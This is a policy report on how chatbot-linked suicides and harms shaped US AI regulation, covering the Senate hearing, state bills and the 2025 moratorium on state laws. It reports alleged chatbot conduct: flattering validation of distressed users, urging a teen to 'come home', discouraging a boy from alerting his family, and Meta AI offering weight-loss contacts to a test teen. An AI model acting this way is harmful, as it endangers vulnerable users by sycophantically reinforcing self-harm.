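# How widely publicized harms to individuals have changed the politics of frontier AI regulation

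## The question, the kinds of rule and the two camps

Frontier AI regulation is the law that applies to the most capable general-purpose AI models and the companies that build them. Much of the early argument for it concerned disasters that had not happened, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system that escapes human control. Since 2023, families, lawyers and reporters have linked AI chatbots to suicides and other harms to named people, and bereaved parents have become influential in AI legislation, especially in the United States.

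This history raises two questions. The first is whether such incidents lead to rules on what chatbots may say and how they must work, rules on who pays for harm, or limits on the most powerful models and their computing power. The second is whether they unite or divide two groups that press for laws: people who worry about the harm AI does now and people who worry about catastrophe.

An individual-harm incident is a publicized death or injury of an identifiable person that people attribute in part to an AI system. The attribution is often disputed. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, defines an incident as an "alleged" harm or near harm, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). The word "alleged" matters here too, because a legislature can act on a family's account long before a court decides what caused a death.

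### Three families of rule

A content and design rule governs what a product may say or how it must work. It might require a notice that the user is talking to a machine, an age limit, or a protocol for users who mention suicide. These rules usually target companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing personal relationship with the user, though each law defines them differently. *AI Companions Are Not Your Teen's Friend* (Branch, 2025) proposes a demanding version that would require the company to connect the user to a trained person if a conversation keeps heading toward self-harm, because a hotline number leaves the user to seek help alone.

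A liability rule determines who can sue over a harm, what they must prove, and who can be penalized. Branch, who works for the consumer group Public Citizen, suggests high liability and compulsory insurance for makers of companion chatbots, modeled on the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which imposed both on oil shippers. Many bills also contain a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent specified harms. Such a duty shapes the product before any harm occurs and can give someone grounds to sue afterwards.

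A frontier safety rule requires developers of the most capable models to assess, disclose or reduce catastrophic risks. For example, the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires signatories to identify, assess and mitigate systemic risks, partly through incident reporting (*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, 2026).

Real bills mix these families of rules. A rule's family depends on which risk it addresses and which companies it covers, and can't be determined from the mechanism it uses alone. Branch also wants independent audits before a company releases a companion chatbot for adolescents. Audits before release resemble frontier safety regulation, but this requirement would apply to a small company with a modest model and would not cover a far more powerful model that isn't marketed as a companion.

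Rules that refer to computing power usually use it to determine which models or developers they cover. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a model or its developer falls under a rule. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, and California's SB 53, a frontier safety law of 2025, uses 10^26. Unlike a cap on computing power, a threshold doesn't by itself limit the size of a training run. A company that has passed 10^26 operations may go on to 10^27, provided it files the reports or publishes the plans the law requires above the threshold.

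The best-known call to restrict AI development came in March 2023, when signers of the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. They endorsed OpenAI's own remark that the most advanced projects might one day agree to limit the growth of compute, and wrote, "That point is now," in a passage reproduced in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023). They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act quickly. A compute threshold imposes neither a pause nor a limit, so a legislature that responds to a teenager's death with a law that mentions 10^26 operations has still not limited anyone's computing power.

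### Two camps and their quarrel

The present-harms camp consists of groups mainly concerned with damage AI does now to children, consumers, workers or minorities. It includes Public Citizen; Common Sense Media, which advises families on media and technology; and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. The catastrophic-risk camp consists of groups mainly concerned with mass-casualty misuse of advanced AI or loss of control over it. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety are typical members. A few organisations work in both camps. Encode, a youth-led group, started with campaigns against biased algorithms and later co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risk that the governor vetoed in 2024. The Center for Humane Technology worked on the effects of social media on young people before it turned to AI, and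 has warned about both kinds of danger.

The pause letter set off the open quarrel. Its signers had cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper on the harms of language models. DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the "AI pause" letter* replied that the harms are "real and present" and result from the acts of people and corporations. It called on regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, told Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter promoted priorities that suited the Future of Life Institute's supporters, and that some people did not have the privilege of ignoring active harms. She also found it unclear what "more powerful than GPT4" meant. Her complaint about the wording had some merit, and it helps explain why later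 bills counted computing operations instead.

Two months later, a one-sentence statement put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signers, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Critics responded in Scientific American by listing harms that AI tools already cause, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and discrimination in housing and health care, and called these the real threat. The two sides disagreed about which dangers deserved scarce attention. They also disagreed about the signers' motives, because the heads of the companies that groups focused on present harms wanted to regulate had signed a warning about a more distant danger.

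By 2024 people were writing about the hostility itself. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, recalls the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's remark that the two communities "despise each other". Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI Aren't Binary*, think the picture of two opposed blocs is misleading, because views on AI vary along more than one dimension and the groups share a good deal of goodwill. There was evidence of this goodwill even in 2023, when VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement against AI harms* reported a joint statement signed by both Gebru and Google DeepMind researchers. It also quoted a policy working group at the Institute for Advanced Study, whose members agreed that present harms and uncertain future hazards both warranted urgent attention.

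The parents of a teenager who died did not simply reinforce one side of an existing dispute. The 2023 dispute was mostly between researchers, about bias, labour and extinction, and children's advocates had little part in it. Critics of present harms also do not all agree on how to protect children. The Kids Online Safety Act, a bill on social media and similar services, passed the Senate in July 2024 and then died in the House. Branch lists civil liberties organisations as well as industry groups among the bill's opponents.

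### Federal and state power

In the United States, much of the fight is over who may legislate. Preemption means that a federal law overrides state law on the same subject. Congress can preempt by setting a national standard, or it can bar the states from acting and replace their laws with little or nothing. Because Congress has passed no comprehensive AI statute and the states have moved first, a broad preemption clause could override most of the AI rules in force. Its sponsors can soften it with a carve-out, an exception that leaves some state laws standing, such as those on child safety. Such a carve-out bears on the second question because children's advocates would keep the state laws they care about most while frontier safety advocates would lose theirs, so the two camps would no longer have the same reason to oppose preemption.

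### What political science predicts

Political scientists have studied for decades how disasters turn into laws. The usual starting point is still John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, which describes three streams: problems that compete for officials' attention, policy ideas that specialists develop, and politics, meaning elections, interest groups and the national mood. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) stresses that the streams are independent, so a solution may exist for years before anyone in power has a problem to attach it to. A policy window is a chance to join all three. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis write that these windows are often brief and that the people who join the streams are policy entrepreneurs, who invest time and resources in a preferred solution.

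A focusing event can open the policy window. In 1997, Thomas Birkland defined the term more strictly as a sudden, relatively rare event that does harm or reveals possible harm, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. He called these *potential* focusing events because nobody can predict how much attention one will draw.

A suicide linked to a chatbot fits this definition only in part. The public and legislators learn of it at the same time, but often months after the death, when the family files a lawsuit or talks to a newspaper. The lawsuit largely takes the place of the explosion or the oil spill in Birkland's cases. Later deaths add to a running count, which is closer to what Kingdon called an indicator. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) see no clear line between events and indicators in *During Disaster*, a study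 of COVID-19. They also cite research in which single events tended not to open policy windows, while accumulated experience did.

Events differ greatly in how much they change the law. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act, which Branch would now copy for chatbots. School shootings fill the agenda in the same way but seldom change the law. DeLeo and colleagues attribute this to the depth of the conflict, saying that each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem to keep rivals off the agenda. In a later conference draft, *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), Birkland retreats from his earlier, more mechanical view. Events may break deadlocks or speed up existing trends, but they do not by themselves create new politics. Advocates hurry to link a previously unsuccessful idea to the new problem, while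 opponents try to slow things down until the alarm fades and the costs become clear.

The advocacy coalition framework, which Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed in the 1980s, deals with alliances. It defines a coalition as a set of actors who share core beliefs about a policy field and coordinate what they do. According to Weible and Nohrstedt (2012), in *The advocacy coalition framework*, the theory predicts that the line-up of allies and opponents on major controversies stays fairly stable for a decade or so, although studies have found both stability and defections. Coalitions give up secondary points before core ones. In the original version, major change required an outside shock, but a shock was never enough because a coalition still had to exploit it. Shocks help by bringing new members and resources, and bereaved parents can easily be seen as both. The framework also allows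 for preemption, in which a higher jurisdiction imposes a policy change on a state where the policy's supporters still hold power.

Two rival predictions follow. The first is that a vivid harm brings allies together by giving them a sympathetic victim, a common opponent in the AI companies, and a chance to pass a frontier safety bill that is already waiting. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) proposed that the camps seek an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people back the same policy for different reasons. Branch also expects child safety to attract both parties.

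The other prediction is that a publicized harm narrows the agenda to that kind of harm. DeLeo and colleagues note that the way people frame an event limits the solutions they consider, and a death after months of conversation with a chatbot suggests a rule about chatbot conversations. Legislators who have passed such a rule may feel that they have dealt with AI. The examples in *Bridging the Gap* tend to support this prediction. Its evidence that high-profile incidents shift AI policy consists of pushback against a discriminatory algorithm in British visa selection, a law on AI in job interviews and a California law that makes bots identify themselves. Each response closely matches the harm people had complained about. Psychologists' work on the identifiable victim effect, the claimed tendency to respond more strongly to one named victim than to statistics about many, is relevant to how strongly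 people respond to a publicized harm, but not to which law results.

Both predictions could come true, since the camps could join to defeat a preemption bill and chatbot rules could still be the only ones to pass. Much depends on what counts as a core belief. If the core belief is that government should impose binding rules on AI companies, the camps already form one loose coalition, and an incident should strengthen it. If it is a view about which dangers should take priority, they are two coalitions, and either might accept a deal that leaves the other with nothing.

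### Four tests for a bill

Four tests help to tell these predictions apart in the history of a particular bill.

1. Did the bill predate the incident? If so, the incident can at most have helped an existing idea along, as Birkland would expect. If not, the incident may have produced the idea.
2. Did its text change afterwards? A frontier safety bill that gains a chatbot clause, or loses its frontier provisions, shows the direction of the pull better than speeches do. Lobbying can also change a text, so the timing and the substance of the amendment both matter.
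3. Did its backers cite the incident? This is weak evidence, because advocates cite whatever moves an audience. Silence tells more: if the sponsors of a frontier bill never mention a famous death, they probably did not think it helped them.
4. Who joined or left the coalition? A coalition can grow without anyone in it having changed their mind. Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025), in *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, examined 3.8 million tweets about the launch of ChatGPT and found that the tone soured mainly because sceptics arrived later, not because early enthusiasts had second thoughts. *Explaining Advocacy Coalition Change with Policy Feedback* likewise explains the growth and decline of coalitions in German energy policy between 1983 and 2013 by tracking the movements of individual actors.

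No combination of answers proves that an incident caused a law. Birkland has looked for an event's effects in the two years after it, and for many of the 2025 and 2026 incidents those two years are not yet over.

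## How suicides and eating disorders linked to chatbots entered politics

Four deaths came up repeatedly in the early politics of chatbots. They did not become public in the order they happened, and the time between a death and its first use in politics ranged from a few weeks to almost two years.

### Four deaths

The first case to reach the press was a Belgian man in his thirties who died by suicide in early 2023 after talking for six weeks with "Eliza", a chatbot on the app Chai. His widow shared the chat logs with reporters, and the newspaper La Libre published her account on 28 March. In the logs, the chatbot reportedly went along with his belief that he could give his life in exchange for AI saving the planet. His widow also said he would still be alive without those conversations, but that is her judgement about the cause. He had already become extremely anxious about climate change,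 and the chatbot was an outlet for that anxiety. Within days Mathieu Michel, Belgium's state secretary for digitalisation, called the death a serious precedent. But the family stayed anonymous, no lawsuit put the logs on the public record, and the case had few consequences.

Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, died in November 2023. She had confided suicidal thoughts to a chatbot on Character.AI, an app on which users talk to invented characters. Senator Amy Klobuchar told a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing, transcribed in *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), that Juliana's parents learned of the conversations only in 2025. They allege that the app contributed to her death. *Age content restrictions could be coming next for AI chatbots*, a report from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that parents of a 13-year-old sued Character.AI on the day of that hearing,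 16 September 2025.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who lived in Florida, died in February 2024 (Insurance Journal, *Parents Slam OpenAI, Character.AI Over Safety in Senate Hearing*, 2025). His mother, Megan Garcia, a lawyer, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google that October, and The New York Times reported the story the same week. His messages show a strong attachment to a chatbot that played a fictional woman. In their last exchange, it urged him to come home to her. Garcia reads that exchange as encouragement to die, but the words she quoted to the Senate don't mention death, so her reading depends on what he had told the chatbot earlier. She also alleges that the company designed its chatbots to make children dependent, and that the chatbots sexually groomed her son and posed as licensed therapists.

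Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died in April 2025. He had used ChatGPT for homework and then, over several months, as a confidant. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August, and the New York Times again published a long article the same day. His father, Matthew Raine (2025), told the Senate in *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* that ChatGPT "groomed" Adam toward suicide. OpenAI denies causing the death and has described his use of the product as misuse.

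| | Death | Wide publicity | Early political use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian man | Early 2023 | 28 March 2023 | Belgian state secretary, within days |
| Juliana Peralta | November 2023 | September 2025 | Senate hearing, 16 September 2025 |
| Sewell Setzer III | February 2024 | October 2024 | Garcia's campaign for chatbot rules in California, by April 2025 |
| Adam Raine | April 2025 | 26 August 2025 | Letter from California's attorney general to OpenAI, 5 September 2025 |

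Garcia took about six months to get from a newspaper story to a state legislature. The Raines' case reached California's attorney general in ten days and the US Senate in three weeks. By then, some lawyers specialised in such suits, an advocacy group had its own test results, and bills were already in progress. Most senators had also heard of ChatGPT, which was probably not true of Character.AI in 2024.

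### What anyone knows about cause and frequency

Legislators took up these deaths before any court had decided what caused any of them. A court will probably never rule on the cause in the Setzer case, because the companies settled it in January 2026 on undisclosed terms.

Chat logs are unusually good evidence of what someone read in the weeks before a death, but much poorer evidence of what would have happened otherwise. Raine told the Senate that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its messages to his son Adam, six times as often as Adam did. OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. Both counts can be right, because a message with a hotline number also mentions suicide, so the larger count mixes warnings with replies that did the opposite. The content of particular messages is more damaging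 to OpenAI than the total. In one, ChatGPT discouraged Adam from leaving a sign that would have alerted his family, and Raine believes a different answer would have saved him.

In *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, Torney (2025) gave the Senate a plausible explanation for such failures on behalf of Common Sense Media. A long conversation fills the model's working memory and pushes out the safety instructions, while the chatbot keeps validating whatever the user feels because its design rewards agreement. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long exchanges. This explains how a chatbot could respond well on the first evening and badly in the third month, which is roughly the pattern the Raines describe.

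Nobody knows how common such harm is, and the best-known figure is weak evidence. Raine told senators that, by Sam Altman's estimate, 1,500 people a week could be talking explicitly about suicide with ChatGPT before killing themselves. Altman had reached that figure in an interview by taking a tenth of the roughly 15,000 people who die by suicide worldwide each week, because about a tenth of the world's population used ChatGPT. That is how many ChatGPT users would be expected among the dead if ChatGPT had no effect. Altman guessed that these people had probably talked about suicide with it, but the figures he used don't show whether they did.

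In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that is more than a million people a week. The company did not estimate how many of them ChatGPT made better or worse.

The surveys of teenagers also can't show whether chatbots contribute to suicide. Torney reported that 72 percent of American teenagers had used an AI companion and that over half used one regularly. Common Sense Media defines companions broadly, including general-purpose chatbots when people use them for emotional support. At the hearing, Senator Katie Britt added that one in three high-school girls had considered suicide. Even if companion use and suicidal thoughts were unrelated, about a quarter of high-school girls would have both used a companion and considered suicide. Some young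 chatbot users would therefore die by suicide even if chatbots were harmless, so a growing list of cases can't by itself show that chatbots cause harm.

Common Sense Media also tested the products, together with a mental health laboratory at Stanford Medicine. Its testers opened accounts as 14-year-olds and wrote to Meta AI, the assistant built into Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook. Meta AI gave an appropriate crisis response in only about one in five conversations that clearly referred to suicide or self-harm. The Washington Post reviewed the tests and corroborated many of the results. The tests are strong evidence that the safeguards failed, but they did not measure how often real teenagers receive inadequate replies or what they do afterwards.

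Research on outcomes is limited and mixed. In a survey that Bethanie Maples and colleagues published in 2024, 3 percent of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika said it had halted their suicidal thoughts, but the survey had no comparison group. A four-week experiment with 981 adults, which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab reported in 2025, found that the people who used ChatGPT most were lonelier, but participants chose how much to use it, so lonelier people may have used it more. Neither study could measure an effect on deaths.

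Prinstein (2025) warns in a footnote to *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, the American Psychological Association's testimony, that several of the papers it cites are preprints or contain preliminary data. He also told Britt that the field desperately needed research on long-term effects. He still urged Congress not to wait, because decades of research on adolescent development already show what teenagers lose when they stop practising relationships with other people. That is a fair argument for precautions that impose little burden, such as reminding users that they are talking to a machine, but a less secure basis for predicting how many lives a particular law would save.

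### From a lawsuit to a hearing

Each of the three American deaths became a public cause largely through a lawsuit. To sue, a family has to name a company, describe what was wrong with its product and present evidence, which in these cases meant the chats. Reporters could then quote a court filing instead of relying on a relative's memory. The Belgian widow had given journalists similar material, but she named no defendant and asked no institution to decide anything.

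The process also determines which deaths the public hears about, because a family that cannot unlock a phone, or does not think to check a chatbot, has no case to bring. The Raines thought of ChatGPT as a study tool. After Adam's death they searched his phone for signs of bullying and found his conversations with the chatbot by chance, according to The Public's Radio's *Their teenage sons died by suicide*.

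Companies also have legal means of keeping material private. A mother from Texas testified at the Senate hearing as Jane Doe. After months on Character.AI, her son was harming himself, and by the time of the hearing he was living in a treatment centre. She said that the company forced her suit into private arbitration under terms that her son had supposedly accepted at 15 and that capped its liability at $100, and then declined to take part. Garcia said that she had not been allowed to read some of Sewell's last messages because Character.AI claimed them as trade secrets. These disputes over procedure angered the senators almost as much as the chats did, and several senators returned to the $100 cap.

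Garcia also took her campaign to Georgia, where she appeared before a state Senate committee in 2025. A Republican member called her case "an earthquake for this country", according to Courthouse News' *Georgia lawmakers grapple with AI threats to children* (2025).

On 25 August 2025, the day before the Raines sued, 44 attorneys general wrote to the companies behind the main chatbots in the largest joint action by state officials that summer. The Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory AI* (2025) presents the letter as a response to leaked internal Meta documents, which showed that the company had approved romantic role-play between its chatbots and children as young as eight. The signers also mentioned cases in which chatbots had allegedly encouraged teenagers toward suicide and murder, but the Meta documents prompted the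 letter.

Earlier that month, Reuters had broken the Meta story and also published an article that, as 404 Media's *Attorneys General To AI Chatbot Companies* recalls, was about an elderly man who died after forming a relationship with a chatbot. Thongbue Wongbandue, 76, fell on his way to meet what he believed was a real woman. Although this case involved a death, a named victim and a well-known company, the attorneys general led the announcement of their letter with the leaked policy on children. The age of the people at risk evidently mattered, as did written proof that a company had approved the conduct. "It's one thing for an algorithm to go astray," Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee said, contrasting that with people who adopt such guidelines on purpose.

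The letter created no new duty, and the National Association of Attorneys General noted that it proposed no specific enforcement action. Engadget's *US Attorneys General tell AI companies they 'will be held accountable'* quotes the signers telling the companies that they had "a legal obligation" to children as consumers. The signers also wrote that conduct that would be unlawful in a human is not excusable in a machine. On this view, existing consumer and criminal law already applied. They added that regulators had been too slow with social media and had learned their lesson. The letter went to thirteen companies, including Chai, more than two years after the Belgian case.

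On 11 September the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots and children. Five days later the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism held a hearing that *US Senate Hearing On 'Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots'* (Lima-Strong, 2025) describes as lawmakers' first major one on chatbot safety. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chaired it, and Richard Durbin of Illinois was the senior Democrat. Durbin remarked that people would think the two had been seated together by mistake. Hawley had invited company executives, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, but none came.

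The hearing gave conservatives their own reasons to care about chatbot harms. Doe described herself as a practising Christian and testified that the chatbot had mocked her family's faith and told her son that his parents were ruining his life. Hawley spent much of his questioning on this, and presented the chatbot as a rival to parental authority. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Addendum to Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2026) reproduces outside material he put into the record, including a statement from the chair of the Digital Childhood Alliance, a child-safety coalition, and a survey on AI by the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group. None of the five witnesses came from an organisation in the catastrophic-risk camp.

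Two days later, Senator Josh Hawley demanded documents from Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap in letters that cited the parents' testimony, according to his *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025). Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the Raines and Garcia wrote to the leaders of two Senate committees the following April and planned to attend the committee vote on a chatbot bill.

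### What the witnesses asked for

Most of the requests were for content and design rules. Garcia wanted age verification that would keep everyone under 18 off chatbots, because she did not think the technology was currently safe for children. Torney asked for age checks and a limit on companion features for minors, including conversations about mental health. Raine called parental controls "the very, very minimum" and said that a chatbot should never discuss suicide or self-harm with a minor. He was also concerned about adults, and said he would not want a 20-year-old spoken to as his son had been. He pointed out that ChatGPT already refused to discuss some political subjects, so OpenAI evidently knew how to make it stop a conversation. Prinstein asked for persistent notices that the user is talking to a machine, a ban on chatbots that pose as licensed professionals, and privacy settings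 that protect minors by default.

The senators pushed for liability more eagerly than the witnesses did. Doe wanted families to keep the right to go to court instead of closed arbitration. Torney and Prinstein asked Congress to settle who is responsible when a chatbot harms someone. Durbin announced a bill, the AI LEAD Act, that would let people sue AI companies in federal court over harm their systems cause. He said from his experience as a trial lawyer that a lawsuit "gets their attention in a hurry". Hawley said reform should start with letting people sue. Liability appeals to legislators who disagree about regulation, because a jury can judge a company's conduct without Congress writing a technical standard.

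Several witnesses also wanted testing before release. Doe asked for safety tests and third-party certification, Torney for mandatory testing and public reports of failures, and Prinstein for independent tests of harm to young people's psychological and social development. Like the audits Branch proposed, these tests resemble frontier safety rules, but they would measure harm to children rather than help with a biological weapon.

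Raine came closest to the concerns of people who fear an AI catastrophe. He complained that OpenAI had compressed months of safety testing on GPT-4o, the model Adam used, into a single week to beat Google to market. They make the same complaint about competition between laboratories. Yet his one formal request was that OpenAI guarantee ChatGPT's safety or withdraw GPT-4o. He did not propose a law on how developers should test their next model. No witness at the hearing asked for a duty to reduce catastrophic risks, a compute threshold or a limit on computing power.

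There was an opening for a broader law, because Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had published a framework in 2023 that would require developers of advanced general-purpose models to get a licence. Blumenthal raised it himself, telling the parents that it might cover AI chatbots but that what they described demanded action "as a separate issue", perhaps inside the Kids Online Safety Act. This is one senator's remark, and it was a sensible tactical judgement given that the framework had stalled. It is also what one would expect if publicized harms narrow the agenda, since a sponsor of frontier regulation heard from the most sympathetic witnesses he was likely to get and proposed to address their problem separately.

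The request to preserve state power was the most useful to both camps. Klobuchar asked whether anyone thought it a good idea to stop the states from regulating AI, and nobody did. Torney made the request in two ways, and the difference later became important. In his spoken testimony he asked Congress to protect states' rights to develop their own AI policies, but in his written statement he asked it not to interfere with state policies that "safeguard children and teens". Only the spoken version would protect a state's frontier safety law, because the written one would be compatible with a preemption bill that had an exception for children.

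### Why eating disorders took a different route

A chatbot caused a scandal over eating disorders long before the Setzer lawsuit. In spring 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, was about to close its telephone helpline, whose staff had recently voted to unionise, and was directing people to a chatbot called Tessa. At the end of May Sharon Maxwell, an activist who had recovered from an eating disorder, posted that Tessa had given her advice on losing weight. The charity took Tessa offline within about a day. Researchers had built Tessa with fixed replies and tested it in a trial, but the company that ran it had since added generative AI, which could compose replies nobody had checked.

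Systematic tests soon followed. In August 2023 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent 180 prompts about eating disorders to three chatbots and three AI image generators, and judged 41 percent of the responses harmful. In August 2025 it tested ChatGPT with prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drug use, and judged 53 percent of 1,200 responses harmful. The researchers wrote the prompts to probe for failures in the safeguards, so the percentages don't show how often ordinary users would see harmful responses.

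Torney brought the most disturbing material of this kind to the Senate. When a tester posing as a 14-year-old described severe food restriction, Meta AI supplied a list of weight-loss influencers. Four days before the hearing, it was still responding approvingly to a test account that hinted at laxative misuse. The hearing allows a rough comparison between the two harms because the same senators heard about both. Three parents testified about suicide and self-harm, while the evidence on eating disorders came from testers posing as teenagers. No senator asked Torney specifically about those tests, and when Britt invited him to describe the most troubling conversations, he listed sexual role-play, self-harm and drugs but not eating disorders. None of the five witnesses requested a rule specifically about eating disorders.

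The history of Instagram suggests that legislators can act on a harm without a named victim, a death or a lawsuit. In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal published internal research from Facebook, which owned Instagram, that a former employee, Frances Haugen, had leaked. In one survey, 32 percent of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. Facebook objected that such findings came from small samples and users' own reports. The story reported no child's death and did not arise from a lawsuit. Haugen testified in October to a Senate subcommittee that Blumenthal chaired, and in February 2022 he and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act. The bill would place a duty of care on platforms, requiring them to take reasonable steps to prevent listed harms, including eating disorders.

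Leaked documents can thus lead to a bill even when no victim has been identified, and leaked documents also prompted the attorneys general's letter four years later. Bereaved parents became important later, when families who blamed social media for their children's deaths lobbied for the act, which the Senate passed 91 to 3. The Tessa case involved neither leaked documents nor a bereaved family. Maxwell was a named complainant, but Tessa's operator was a charity rather than a large technology company, and it removed the chatbot almost at once, so legislators had little to demand.

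Chatbot bills have mostly either listed disordered eating among other harms or omitted it. AB 1064, which California's governor vetoed in October 2025, would have prohibited chatbots for children from foreseeably encouraging disordered eating, suicide, self-harm, violence or drug use. California did enact SB 243, which requires operators to have a protocol on suicide and self-harm but doesn't mention eating disorders. New York's companion law and the GUARD Act, the federal bill that Hawley and Blumenthal introduced after the hearing, don't mention them either, though the GUARD Act's ban on companions for minors would indirectly reduce the risk.

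Nobody built a campaign around eating disorders and chatbots, probably because no widely publicized lawsuit blames a chatbot for a death from an eating disorder. Anorexia is among the deadliest psychiatric illnesses, but eating disorders develop over months or years and usually have several causes, so a family would find it hard to point to a final conversation the way the Raines and Garcia could. The lack of such a case explains less well why there is no separate law, because advocates already had a bill that named eating disorders, and Blumenthal was offering to add chatbots to it.

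A rule on eating disorders would also be harder to write. A legislature can require a chatbot to respond to suicidal statements with the number of the national 988 crisis line. Eating disorders have no equally prominent national line, and the charity that ran the best-known one had just closed it. It is also less clear which statements should trigger a response, because a teenager's question about calories may be ordinary or a symptom of illness.

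## The defeat of the federal ban on state AI laws, 2025

In June 2025, Congress came close to stopping the states from enforcing most of their AI laws, possibly including the chatbot rules that Megan Garcia wanted from California. It had not yet held a major hearing on chatbots and children.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, proposed a pause on state AI laws in 2024. Supporters argued that companies could not compete with China while following different rules in each state. Sam Altman told Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, that he could hardly imagine how OpenAI would comply with 50 sets of regulations. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) describes the pause as the top priority of large technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta.

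### From the House to a vote at four in the morning

On 22 May the House passed the One Big Beautiful Bill, President Trump's package of tax and spending measures. It included a moratorium that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing any law regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Few people noticed the clause at first. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the 940-page bill and said two weeks later that she hadn't known the moratorium was in it.

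The Senate was using budget reconciliation, which lets a bill pass with a simple majority but excludes provisions that are mainly about something other than the budget. It therefore could not copy the House text, so Cruz made the ban a condition on federal money. His original proposal would have shut states that regulated AI out of a $42 billion broadband fund, according to Insurance Journal (2025). A later version applied only to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. The Senate parliamentarian, who rules on whether provisions qualify for reconciliation, let the conditional version stay.

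Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was one of the few Republican senators who openly opposed the ban. On Sunday 29 June she and Cruz announced a compromise that cut it to five years. The Hill's *GOP senators reach deal on AI regulation ban* lists the new exemptions as state laws on unfair or deceptive practices, children's online safety, child sexual abuse material and publicity rights, which let people control the use of their name, image and voice. An exempt law still could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Blackburn accepted partly because she thought the deal would help the Kids Online Safety Act through Cruz's committee, according to a Politico report that Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* cites.

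The deal lasted about a day. At eight on Monday evening Blackburn called the provision "not acceptable", and an hour later she filed an amendment to remove it, with the Democrat Maria Cantwell as co-sponsor. The Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1 at 4:24 on Tuesday morning (Senate Press Gallery, 2025). Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted no. Trump signed the larger bill on 4 July without a moratorium.

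The lopsided count is a poor guide to how senators felt about state AI laws, because most Republicans gave up once the outcome was clear, and Cruz himself voted to strike his own provision. According to Nguyen in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, the Senate was split roughly 50–50 when Blackburn joined Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and the Democrats, and Susan Collins of Maine then tipped it against the ban. A handful of Republicans decided the outcome, and Blackburn was the only one known to have changed her mind twice.

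### Who opposed it, and what they wanted to protect

By the end of June, opponents of the ban included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to Inside Privacy, a legal blog. The 260 state legislators who signed a letter against it included almost equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats. Many private groups explained their opposition in statements that Cantwell's staff collected in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*.

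| Opponents | What they wanted to protect |
|---|---|
| Republican governors | State authority, and laws on sexual deepfakes, artists' likenesses and disclosure of AI |
| Attorneys general | Consumer protection laws, which they enforce |
| State legislators | Laws they had just passed, such as a Texas law protecting children |
| Unions | Jobs threatened by automation, transport safety, and the right to sue over harm |
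| Civil rights groups | Laws against discrimination in housing, credit and employment |
| Child-safety groups and bereaved parents | Laws on AI companions, social media and sexual images of children |
| Songwriters and other artists | Control over their voices, likenesses and work |
| Populist conservatives | States' rights, children, copyright and conservative speech |
| Catastrophic-risk groups | The states' freedom to pass frontier safety laws |

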